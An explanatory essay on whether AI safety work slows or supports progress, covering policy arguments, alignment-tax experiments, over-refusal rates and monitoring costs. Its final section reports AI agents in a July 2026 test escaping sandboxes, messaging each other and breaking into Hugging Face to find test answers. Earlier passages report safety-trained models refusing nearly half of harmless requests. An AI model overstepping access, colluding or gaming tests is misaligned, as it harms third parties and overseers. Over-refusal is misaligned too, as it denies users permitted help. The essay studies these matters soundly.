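# Does AI safety work slow progress or support it? Evidence from AI and from earlier technologies

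## The two claims and what would decide between them

AI safety is research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. People who work on it train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release, monitor how they behave in use and study how they work internally. This takes staff, time and computing power that a company could otherwise use to make its systems more powerful. Executives, investors and officials disagree about how safety work affects AI progress as a whole. Some think it slows progress. Others think it helps AI spread, because people adopt a technology only when they trust it, and that companies which release systems too early create larger problems later.

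*Capability* here means how well an AI system can perform tasks, whatever their purpose. *Safety* means how unlikely a system is to cause serious harm, whether through its own behaviour, misuse or error. *Progress* can mean either growth in the capability of the best models or growth in the benefits people get from existing models. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told a conference that even if development froze, companies would be using perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the technology's possible value (reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). If Amodei is right, the benefits could keep growing for years while the most advanced models improved more slowly.

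### The cost claim

David Sacks, a technology investor who served as the White House's "AI czar" and still advises President Trump, is the best-known proponent of the view that safety measures slow AI down. In August 2026 he attacked the idea of a regulatory agency for AI as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He wrote that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Two months earlier, Sacks had said that America was only six to nine months ahead of China, so every month counted (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

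On those figures, a three-month approval process would use up between a third and a half of the lead. If the delay stayed at three months, every model would arrive three months late, but the lead would shrink only once. For it to keep shrinking, delay would also have to weaken the next model. The policy analyst Dean Ball described how this might happen in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced. He argued that laboratories earn back a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins fall. Each week of waiting shortens that period, so the laboratory earns less from the model and has less to spend on the next.

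Sacks objects to compulsory approval on top of what companies already do, not to safety itself. In September 2026 he said that making AI safe was the developers' own job, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In July he had called for "permissionless innovation" with risks handled "in a targeted way", as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported. Amodei wants compulsory approval but concedes part of Sacks' point. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that regulation can reduce a product's benefits directly and discourage innovation indirectly, and that regulators often lack the information to judge well.

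The claim that safety work slows progress depends on three premises: that approval takes long enough to significantly reduce the lead over rivals, that rivals don't face the same burden, and that falling a few months behind does lasting damage. Kahn disputes the second, pointing out that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's.

### The trust claim

Amodei and six other former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. They then found what Amodei calls "synergies" between safety work and building models that large companies want to buy. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. Some safety research addresses problems that customers also want solved. A bank, for example, wants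 a model that follows instructions, keeps information confidential and does not invent facts, and researchers who study how to make a model follow human intentions are working on much the same thing. Evidence is needed to tell whether this overlap explains Anthropic's sales.

The strongest form of the claim concedes that safety work has drawbacks but holds that its benefits are greater. It also holds that if one company wins customers by being careful, others have to copy it, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls a "race to the top". Amodei has acknowledged the drawbacks, saying in February 2026 that Anthropic is under great commercial pressure and that its safety work makes things "even harder for ourselves", as reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*.

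A related argument concerns *premature deployment*, which means putting a technology into wide use before anyone understands its main dangers or can control them. This argument draws on the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei cites. The dilemma is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. That is a reason to delay releasing a system, but it is also a reason to delay regulating it. Amodei used it in the second way when discussing 2023 and 2024, when laws written in advance might have missed the real risks while burdening companies with pointless paperwork.

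### The laboratories' middle position

In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the position that the large laboratories have mostly taken since. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that safety and capability often have to advance together, and that treating them as separate is "a false dichotomy", because the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The next sentence, which is quoted less often, adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to rise. This condition matters because safety could advance alongside capability and still fall further behind it.

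By September 2026 people who shared Altman's premise were drawing opposite conclusions from it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also spoke of "a false choice" between speed and safe products, and concluded that companies should run as fast as they can. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that nobody wants an AI agent that does not do what they ask, so laboratories already have a strong incentive to fix the problem. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman and Amodei agreed that development needed to slow down. All four can accept that safety helps sell AI, but they disagree about whether commercial demand will make AI safe enough.

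### Complements, trade-offs and the level of the question

Two things are *complements* when more of one makes the other easier to get or more valuable. There is a *trade-off* between them when having more of one requires giving up some of the other. Car brakes have both relationships with speed, and whether they slow a car down depends on the journey. Brakes add weight, which reduces acceleration, so a car without them would be faster on an endless, empty, straight road. On a road with bends and traffic, a driver who cannot stop has to crawl, so brakes let the car go faster.

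We can ask whether safety work slows AI progress or supports it on at least four levels. For a single model, the question is whether making it safer makes it worse at other tasks, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. For a single laboratory, the question is whether safety work leaves the company with more money and better models, or with less money and worse ones. The answers can differ. A filter that slows a chatbot and blocks some harmless requests makes the model less capable, but it may also be the reason a hospital signs a contract with the company.

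Competition can change the answer again. The hospital may only have switched suppliers, which helps the careful company but does nothing for AI as a whole. The careful company may also lose to its rivals. 吕 (2026), in *保安全还是保速度？*, an analysis for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a prisoner's dilemma: if all the leading laboratories slow down together, the gain in safety may be large, but if only some do, the others press on. Anthropic seems to see it this way too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as saying that it will not slow its development unless the whole industry does. Investment adds to the pressure for speed. According to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and laboratories will have to outpace competitors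 to earn a profit on it.

The widest level is a whole technology over decades. An accident at one company can turn the public against all of them, so a safety measure that every laboratory finds burdensome might still leave the industry larger in the end. The measure might also only delay the technology's benefits.

Much of the disagreement between Sacks and Amodei arises because their claims apply at different levels, and both claims could be true. "Synergies" describes what happens inside one company that chooses its own safety work, while "Queues" describes what happens to a country's whole industry when a government imposes such work.

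### How much safety, and how soon

The amount of safety work also matters. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory has a budget of 100 units, and its model's capability falls in proportion to the budget it moves to safety. As safety spending increases, the share of potential customers willing to use the model rises quickly at first and then levels off. Multiplying capability by that share gives a rough measure of the good the model does.

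| Units spent on safety | Capability | Customers willing to use it | Capability × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 10 | 90 | 80% | 72 |
| 20 | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| 30 | 70 | 92% | 64.4 |

The first ten units of safety work add 22 points, the next ten add nothing, and the last ten take away 7.6. A laboratory that does all thirty units scores 64.4, compared with 50 if it did none. It is right that safety work has helped, and its critics are also right that it does too much. Evidence that careful companies prosper therefore does not show that more care would make them prosper further, and evidence that one extra test was wasteful does not show that companies could drop testing.

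The two camps also differ in the timescales they assume. A queue delays work this month, while the accident it might prevent would come at an unknown time. Trust that grows slowly comes too late to help if a lead of six to nine months permanently settles who controls AI, but a delay of a few months matters little if AI spreads over decades, as electricity did. Amodei thinks another year or two of the present trend would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He still reaches the opposite conclusion from Sacks because he expects the worst dangers to arrive in the same period as the gains.

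### The two causal chains

The trust claim and the premature-deployment claim each need several things to be true in sequence, and either fails if a single link does.

| Link | Observation that would break it |
|---|---|
| **Trust:** safety work makes systems safer | In real use, models with a lot of safety work cause serious harm as often as models with little |
| People notice | Buyers cannot tell a safer system from a less safe one |
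| People who trust a system use it more | Use grows just as fast among people who distrust AI |
| Use pays for progress | Spending on new models stays the same whether or not customers come |
| **Premature deployment:** a developer releases a system early | The developer already understood the main dangers and could control them |
| The early release causes harm | A later release would have caused the same harm |
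| People turn against the technology | Customers only switch to another maker |
| The reaction causes lasting delay | Use recovers sooner than the time that early release gained |

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports the first link of the trust chain by arguing that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, test it and hold it back when something looks wrong. It is harder to show that the public notices. Sacks has a rival explanation for why so many Americans distrust AI. At Davos in January 2026 he called the "doomer" outlook a "self-inflicted injury", according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, talk about safety lowers trust. Amodei replied to similar criticism in August that AI faces "a crisis of trust" which warnings did not mainly cause. Yet the remedy he proposed was to deliver the promised benefits, such as cures for cancer, which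 is different from making AI safer. Surveys that track opinion before and after accidents, public warnings and useful new products could distinguish between these explanations.

The safety that customers buy is also narrower than safety in the full sense. Zuckerberg's argument covers agents that fail to do what their users want. But a model that helps someone build a biological weapon does what its user wants, and the victims are not customers. The need to win customers' trust could therefore lead companies to invest in reliability but not in protection against misuse, unless buyers also care about strangers or the law makes companies liable for the harm.

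The last link in the premature-deployment chain depends on whether the setback lasts longer than the time gained by releasing early. If a company releases a system a year early and sets off a scare that delays the industry by six months, the technology is still ahead, though the people it hurt may not be. A slump after an accident might also have happened anyway for another reason, such as high prices. The laboratories themselves can also object to the link from early release to harm. OpenAI favours iterative deployment, the release of successive versions so that use reveals faults, and its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that theory alone cannot predict them all. Where that is true, waiting delays the discovery of a fault without preventing it.

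Early release can also do lasting damage even without public anger. Once other people have built on a design, changing it may be much harder than getting it right at the start would have been. This argument fails where late repairs are easy.

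## What safety training does to a model's other abilities

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of writing, adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts each next word well. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can translate, summarise and write programs, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks or to refuse dangerous requests. Developers add those habits in a second, much shorter stage called fine-tuning. The alignment tax arises during fine-tuning because the adjustments that build a new habit also change weights that older skills depend on.

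*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method that became standard. The team at OpenAI began with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second program, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. GPT-3 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or preference training for short. Training a model to refuse can be simpler, because the developer can have it imitate example refusals to harmful requests.

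### Why new training overwrites old skills

The reward model scores only the answers it is given. If these all come from English conversations, a change that improves the model's conversation but damages its French still earns a high score. Both skills use the same weights and nothing in the training protects the French, so it can get worse without anyone noticing. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

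Ouyang and colleagues found that after preference training, GPT-3 did worse at answering questions about a passage and at translating French into English. Mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training undid most of the damage. The model then beat the original GPT-3 on one test of common sense, but it still trailed on translation and on two reading tests. The team wanted to keep such losses small because people will prefer to use unaligned models if alignment reduces ability too much.

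Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the abilities of a small open model with 3 billion parameters during preference training. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

The team then compared ways to limit the forgetting, such as stopping early or penalising large changes to the weights. Most of these preserved old skills but gave up some of the gain in reward. Averaging the weights from before and after training gave the best trade-off. If a weight was 0.2 before and 0.6 after, an equal average sets it to 0.4. Training again on some of the original text worked less well than averaging on two of three tests, even when the team used four times as much of this text as preference data. That was still only about 0.01% of the model's original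 training data, too little to cover everything it might forget.

### Small models lost ability and large ones gained

A few months before Ouyang and colleagues published their results, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had raised the worry about an alignment tax, a loss of other abilities, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They tested a very mild form of alignment that did not change the model's weights. They placed 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each request, and the model continued in the same manner. On two programming tests, the conversations made small models worse, apparently by confusing them, but improved the performance of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Models of every size did slightly worse with the conversations on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Askell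 and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested a stronger intervention, full preference training with separate data for helpfulness and for avoiding harm. Small models again lost ability on a broad set of language tests, but the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, improved on every test except TriviaQA. Preference training also made models specialised in code better at programming. The team answered the question of whether alignment compromises capability with "an almost-categorical no" for large models. They attributed this partly to larger models being less prone to catastrophic forgetting, and warned that studies confined to small models could therefore mislead.

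The same experiment did find a conflict between two goals of the training itself, helpfulness and harmlessness. For example, an assistant that refuses every request is harmless but unhelpful. A reward model trained only on helpfulness rankings did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of data eased the conflict, more so in larger models.

### Refusal training and reasoning models

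These early tests mostly required short answers. Since late 2024, developers have built reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained its R1 model to reason, then gave it safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed the same order with open models of about 32 billion parameters to find out how safety training affects reasoning ability.

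They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful questions, using one of two sets of answers. DirectRefusal, which they built, has a short, fixed piece of "thinking" followed by a refusal. SafeChain, from another research group, has long reasoning before the answer. To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and had an automatic judge count the harmful answers. To measure reasoning, they used competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). These are the results for their main model, s1.1-32B, in percent.

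| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training raised the average reasoning score by almost 23 points and more than tripled the share of harmful answers. Fine-tuning with DirectRefusal then eliminated nearly all the harmful answers, but it lowered the score by more than reasoning training had raised it. This fine-tuning took ten minutes on eight chips. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points but left almost a third of the answers harmful.

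Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other reasoning models built from the same starting point, using GPQA alone.

| Stage | DeepSeek32B: GPQA | DeepSeek32B: harmful | LIMO32B: GPQA | LIMO32B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reasoning training | 55.6 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 29.5 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 40.4 | 6.3 | 34.9 | 1.2 |
| Then SafeChain | 54.6 | 42.1 | 41.4 | 30.5 |

Training LIMO32B on the SafeChain dataset lowered its reasoning score by 8 points without making it safer. The reasoning ability that models lose in safety training therefore cannot be explained simply by gains in safety, and some of the loss comes from poor training data.

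These models lost ability even though their sizes fall between those of the two Anthropic models that gained it. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic's team rewarded helpful answers as well as harmless ones, while Huang and colleagues trained on harmful questions alone. A model trained 1,000 times to produce the same brief thought may also reason too briefly about a mathematics problem that needs pages of working. A company that mixes refusals with ordinary tasks in training should see a smaller loss of ability. Huang and colleagues also measure safety crudely. One question they treat as harmful asks for a Spanish swear word, and refusing to answer it would make few users feel safer.

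The tripling of harmful answers suggests that gains in capability can reduce safety. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested this without changing any weights, using Qwen3 models whose users can switch thinking on or off. With thinking on, the share of unsafe answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points at all four model sizes tested. It rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, which has 8 billion parameters. Larger models were mostly safer than smaller ones.

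However, a reasoning model can still be safer than its rivals. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study by Huawei researchers, compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family. The researchers credit the models' ability to reflect on a request before answering. But the models also differ in who trained them and how, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

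### What the 2026 repairs recover

Training on SafeChain, whose answers came from another DeepSeek model, had lowered DeepSeek32B's reasoning score by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suspected that a model loses less reasoning ability when it trains on text resembling its own. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a method on this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They have the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words, discard rewrites that ramble or comment on the task, and then train the model on the rewritten set.

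The table shows average reasoning scores with and without the rewriting. STAR-1 and R1-ACT are two other sets of safety examples. The last column compares the repaired model with the same model before any safety training.

| Model size and safety data | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With rewritten data | Tax remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 9.1 |
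| 7 billion, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 13.7 |
| 7 billion, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 15.5 |
| 32 billion, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 8.3 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the accuracy the small model lost from DirectRefusal, but only a fifth of what it lost from STAR-1. Safety scores mostly stayed within about 3 points of those from ordinary training. Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten, which supports the idea that unfamiliar text causes much of the loss.

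Only the combination of rewritten data and low-rank adaptation improved safety with no average loss in reasoning. Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added weights instead of changing every weight. With rewritten data, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's safety average from 38.3% to 98.7% and its reasoning average from 57.8 to 59.2. With the original data, the safety average stayed at 38.3%, so reasoning was preserved because the model had learned almost nothing.

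Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead try to protect reasoning during training. At each step they calculate which change to the weights would improve safety and which would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that would worsen reasoning and apply the rest. The protection is exact only for very small steps, but training consists of many small steps. They train on mathematics, programming and general questions at the same time.

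Average ability barely changed after safety training. It went from 45.9 to 47.4 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5 to 64.8 at 7 billion and from 73.4 to 73.8 at 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score more than doubled, from 44.0 to 92.8, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Because the model also practised reasoning during the training, the comparison makes safety training look better than it should. A fairer comparison would give the original model the same practice without the safety lessons, since safety training may have prevented some improvement that the model would otherwise have made.

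Mathematics and science benchmarks also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, a loss that users notice at once. Before Sun and colleagues' safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% of harmless test requests that resemble dangerous ones. Afterward, it refused 47.67%. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered this to 22.33%, still almost five times the starting rate. The safety scores that Sun and colleagues report beside the ability results match the version trained without those extra examples, so the model that kept its average ability appears to be the one that refused nearly half of these requests.

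Xie and colleagues found the same problem. Their original model answered every harmless request on a similar test, but after training on the full DirectRefusal set it answered only half. Training on just ten examples raised its safety average from 38.3% to 89.3%, but the model then refused almost half of the harmless requests. It seems to have learned only roughly when to refuse, and more examples of the same kind did not teach it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

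*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The gains in large models in 2022 and the low-rank result are evidence against "inevitably", at least for average scores. The survey's claim that repairs usually leave a slight loss is better supported. In the 2026 experiments, the remaining loss ranged from nothing to about 15 points of average reasoning, in addition to false refusals.

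### The geometry of the tax

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation for why safety training might weaken one skill a great deal and another not at all. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer and that moving it in another makes the model better at some skill. The angle between these two directions is *a*. Training moves the point, and the developer limits the length of the move to *B* to keep the model close to the original.

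To find the most safety that a move can buy, split it into a part along the skill direction and a part at right angles to it. The first part is the change in capability, *C*. By Pythagoras's theorem, the second part can be no longer than √(B² − C²). The safety direction can be split in the same way, into cos *a* along the skill direction and sin *a* at right angles to it. The first part of the move therefore adds *C* × cos *a* to safety. The second adds at most sin *a* × √(B² − C²), which it reaches when it points straight along the remaining part of the safety direction. Adding the two gives the frontier:

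safety gain = C × cos a + sin a × √(B² − C²)

Young defines the tax rate for a single skill as the square of cos *a*. With *B* set to 1, the formula gives these values.

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at the greatest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

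The tax rate is the same at 60° and 120°, and so is the safety available without any change in capability. But a developer who pursues safety alone gains half a unit of capability at 60° and loses half a unit at 120°. Whether safety work supports progress depends on the sign of that change, which the tax rate doesn't show because squaring removes the minus sign. The tax rate measures only how strongly safety and a skill are linked.

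The missing sign also affects how Young reads the extreme cases. At 0° the formula reduces to safety gain = *C*, so each unit of capability brings a unit of safety, and the two are perfect complements. Young calls the trade-off at 0° "linear and unavoidable", but that describes 180°, where the safety gain equals −*C*. Young also writes that a tax rate of 1 means any safety gain requires a loss of capability. This is true at 180°, but at 0° a safety gain requires a gain in capability. Elsewhere Young does derive a "negative tax", in which improving capability helps to improve safety, so the mathematics allows for complements even though the name "tax rate" suggests a trade-off.

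The formula also implies that developers can improve both safety and a skill unless the two directions are exactly opposed, at 180°. At 120°, improving safety alone harms the skill, but a move halfway between the two directions improves both by 0.5. At 60°, the halfway move improves both by 0.87. A loss of capability may therefore come from training only for safety, rather than from the two goals being incompatible. This fits the better results from training on safety and reasoning together.

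Young's theory also suggests why safety training might reduce large models' other abilities less. A model has to fit more concepts into its internal space than the space has dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap slightly. For a fixed number of skills unrelated to safety, the part of the tax that comes from this accidental overlap is roughly the number of skills divided by the number of dimensions. With 100 such skills, it would be about 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Any overlap that comes from the nature of the tasks would remain at every model size. The accidental part would not shrink either if the number of skills grew in proportion to the number of dimensions.

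All this assumes that safety and skills behave like straight directions, which is at best approximately true, and only for small changes. Young presents the fit with earlier experiments as an illustration, not as evidence. The theory predicts that some losses should fade as models grow and others should level off, which laboratories could check by plotting the loss on each task against model size.

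### Safety scores that rise with capability

To find out whether safety and capability go together, researchers need to measure them separately, which many tests fail to do. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of several dozen language models on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and used them to calculate one general capability score for each model. This score captured about 70% of the differences between the models' scores. They then compared the models' ranking by general capability with their ranking on each safety test, using a scale from 100% (the same order) to −100% (the reverse order).

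| Safety test | What it measures | Match with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
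| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 67.5% on average, so the first three tests in the table track general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test. About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined were of this kind. A company can raise its score on such a test by training a larger model and then report the result as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

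Researchers have used GPQA to measure both safety and reasoning ability. Ren and colleagues include it among the safety tests because researchers use it to study how people might supervise systems that know more than they do. Huang and colleagues use it to measure how much reasoning ability models lose in safety training. The same drop in GPQA score could therefore count as a loss of safety in the first study and as a side effect of making a model safer in the second.

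How closely a measure correlates with accuracy can depend as much on its formula as on its topic. Two common measures of calibration both test whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. The other measure leaves out that component, and its correlation was only 20.1%.

These results don't prove whether capability produces safety. The companies with the strongest models may also spend the most on safety, which would be a confounder (a third factor affecting both scores). The results for weapons knowledge are close to true by definition, since greater knowledge of biology will include more knowledge of dangerous biology. Good refusals or filters might still keep that knowledge from users. The study only covers models up to 2024, so individual figures may have changed.

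As models became more capable, they scored higher on tests of accuracy and moral knowledge. Resistance to manipulation and protection against weapons misuse did not improve in the same way, so a laboratory has to work on them deliberately. Customer demand may follow a similar pattern, rewarding reliability but not protection against misuse.

Even where safety improves with capability, it may not improve fast enough. In March 2026, the alignment researcher Boaz Barak published *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, whose graphs represent intuitions rather than data. Barak thinks more capable models have so far been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developer's written rules. But developers are giving them more consequential work, and he thinks alignment has not kept up with the higher stakes. Suppose a new model makes half as many serious errors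 per task, but people give it four times as many tasks of the same importance. The number of serious errors doubles even though the model is safer. This would not meet Altman's 2023 condition that safety progress has to rise relative to capability progress.

One advantage Barak sees in current models is that they show little sign of scheming or colluding with each other, so developers can use them to monitor other models where human supervision is no longer enough. If models started to scheme or collude, it would become hard even to measure how well aligned they are.

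### Preference training as a product

Preference training began as safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgements to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, because people often cannot write down exactly what they want a machine to do. Amodei then wanted to try the method on language, and in 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that the team wanted a language model that could take human feedback and hold a meaningful conversation about human values. This goal was one reason for building larger models, and the work led to GPT-2 and GPT-3.

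The commercial value became clear with InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues' version of GPT-3. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. That figure excludes safeguards that run each time someone uses a model. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. Bai and colleagues likewise expected aligned models to be easier to use and deploy. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

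Customers mostly liked InstructGPT for its helpfulness. It followed instructions far better than GPT-3 and invented facts about half as often when working from a supplied text. But Ouyang and colleagues had not trained it to refuse, and it usually did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. When they instructed it to write something toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training technique came from safety research, but the first product it improved was easier to misuse in this respect.

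Some people in the AI safety community conclude that safety researchers sped up the race they feared. They point out that preference training made language models usable by the public, and that Amodei's team pushed for rapid growth in model size and published its methods. ChatGPT's success then drew money into the field and set off an emergency response at Google. They consider the safety gains superficial and think any company would have had to provide them anyway, because customers and regulators would have insisted.

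Christiano answered the charge about preference training in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 post on the Alignment Forum. He argued that more ambitious ways of supervising AI also depend on learning from costly human judgements, so researchers had to make the simple version work before they could study where it fails. He thought preference training had little effect on the speed of AI progress, because imitating good examples would have worked nearly as well for the products of the time and companies would have adopted preference training themselves as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding it back might have hidden what models could do, so that progress came later and more abruptly.

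In the InstructGPT tests, contractors preferred the fully trained model about 73% of the time over one that had only imitated examples. Given that clear advantage, "nearly as well" seems to overstate how well imitation works, though the preference doesn't show how many customers a company would have lost by relying on it. Christiano's other point gets support from his critics, because if any company would soon have fine-tuned its models in much the same way, inventing the technique early cannot have brought chatbots forward by much. The critics have a stronger case against the decision to build much larger models quickly. They guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but nobody can test this.

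## What safety work costs a laboratory, and what a failure costs it

Besides fine-tuning models for safety, a laboratory employs people to test them, waits for the results, runs extra programs to monitor the models in use, and loses some business when a model refuses harmless requests. Companies publish few of these costs, and they mostly give percentages rather than sums of money.

### Staff, testing and computing

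Staff costs are the hardest to find. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but not how many.

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside testers had access to it for several months, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They worked on unfinished versions while OpenAI was still training the model, so the testing did not necessarily delay the launch by several months. Only testing that remains after training ends holds up a release. If regulators looked only at finished models, the approval queue that Sacks fears would fall entirely after training.

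Once a model is in use, companies run programs called classifiers alongside it to scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and raised refusals of ordinary customer requests by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported that the extra computing had fallen to about 1% and the refusals to 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. Most of the saving came from checking all traffic with a detector that needs very little computing and sending only suspicious cases to one that needs much more. These refusal rates are far below the 22% that Sun and colleagues found after safety training, partly because customers seldom make the dangerous-looking requests used in that test.

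While filters for customers became cheaper, laboratories began to need safeguards in more places. In August 2026 OpenAI extended its monitoring of models that it was still training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar combination of cheap and expensive checks. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong.

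OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. The company told reporters that it would not pass the cost on to customers, but did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If monitored work made up a quarter of a laboratory's computing, its total computing would rise by 5%. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. The new rules cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

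Laboratories may next have to spend more time on safety paperwork. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that laboratories should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. If laboratories adopt this, some of the waiting will move from the weeks before release into training.

### The breach of July 2026

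OpenAI extended its monitoring after a failure during a July test of how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents, which take many actions in sequence without a person directing each one. They ran inside sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents that should have worked separately found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

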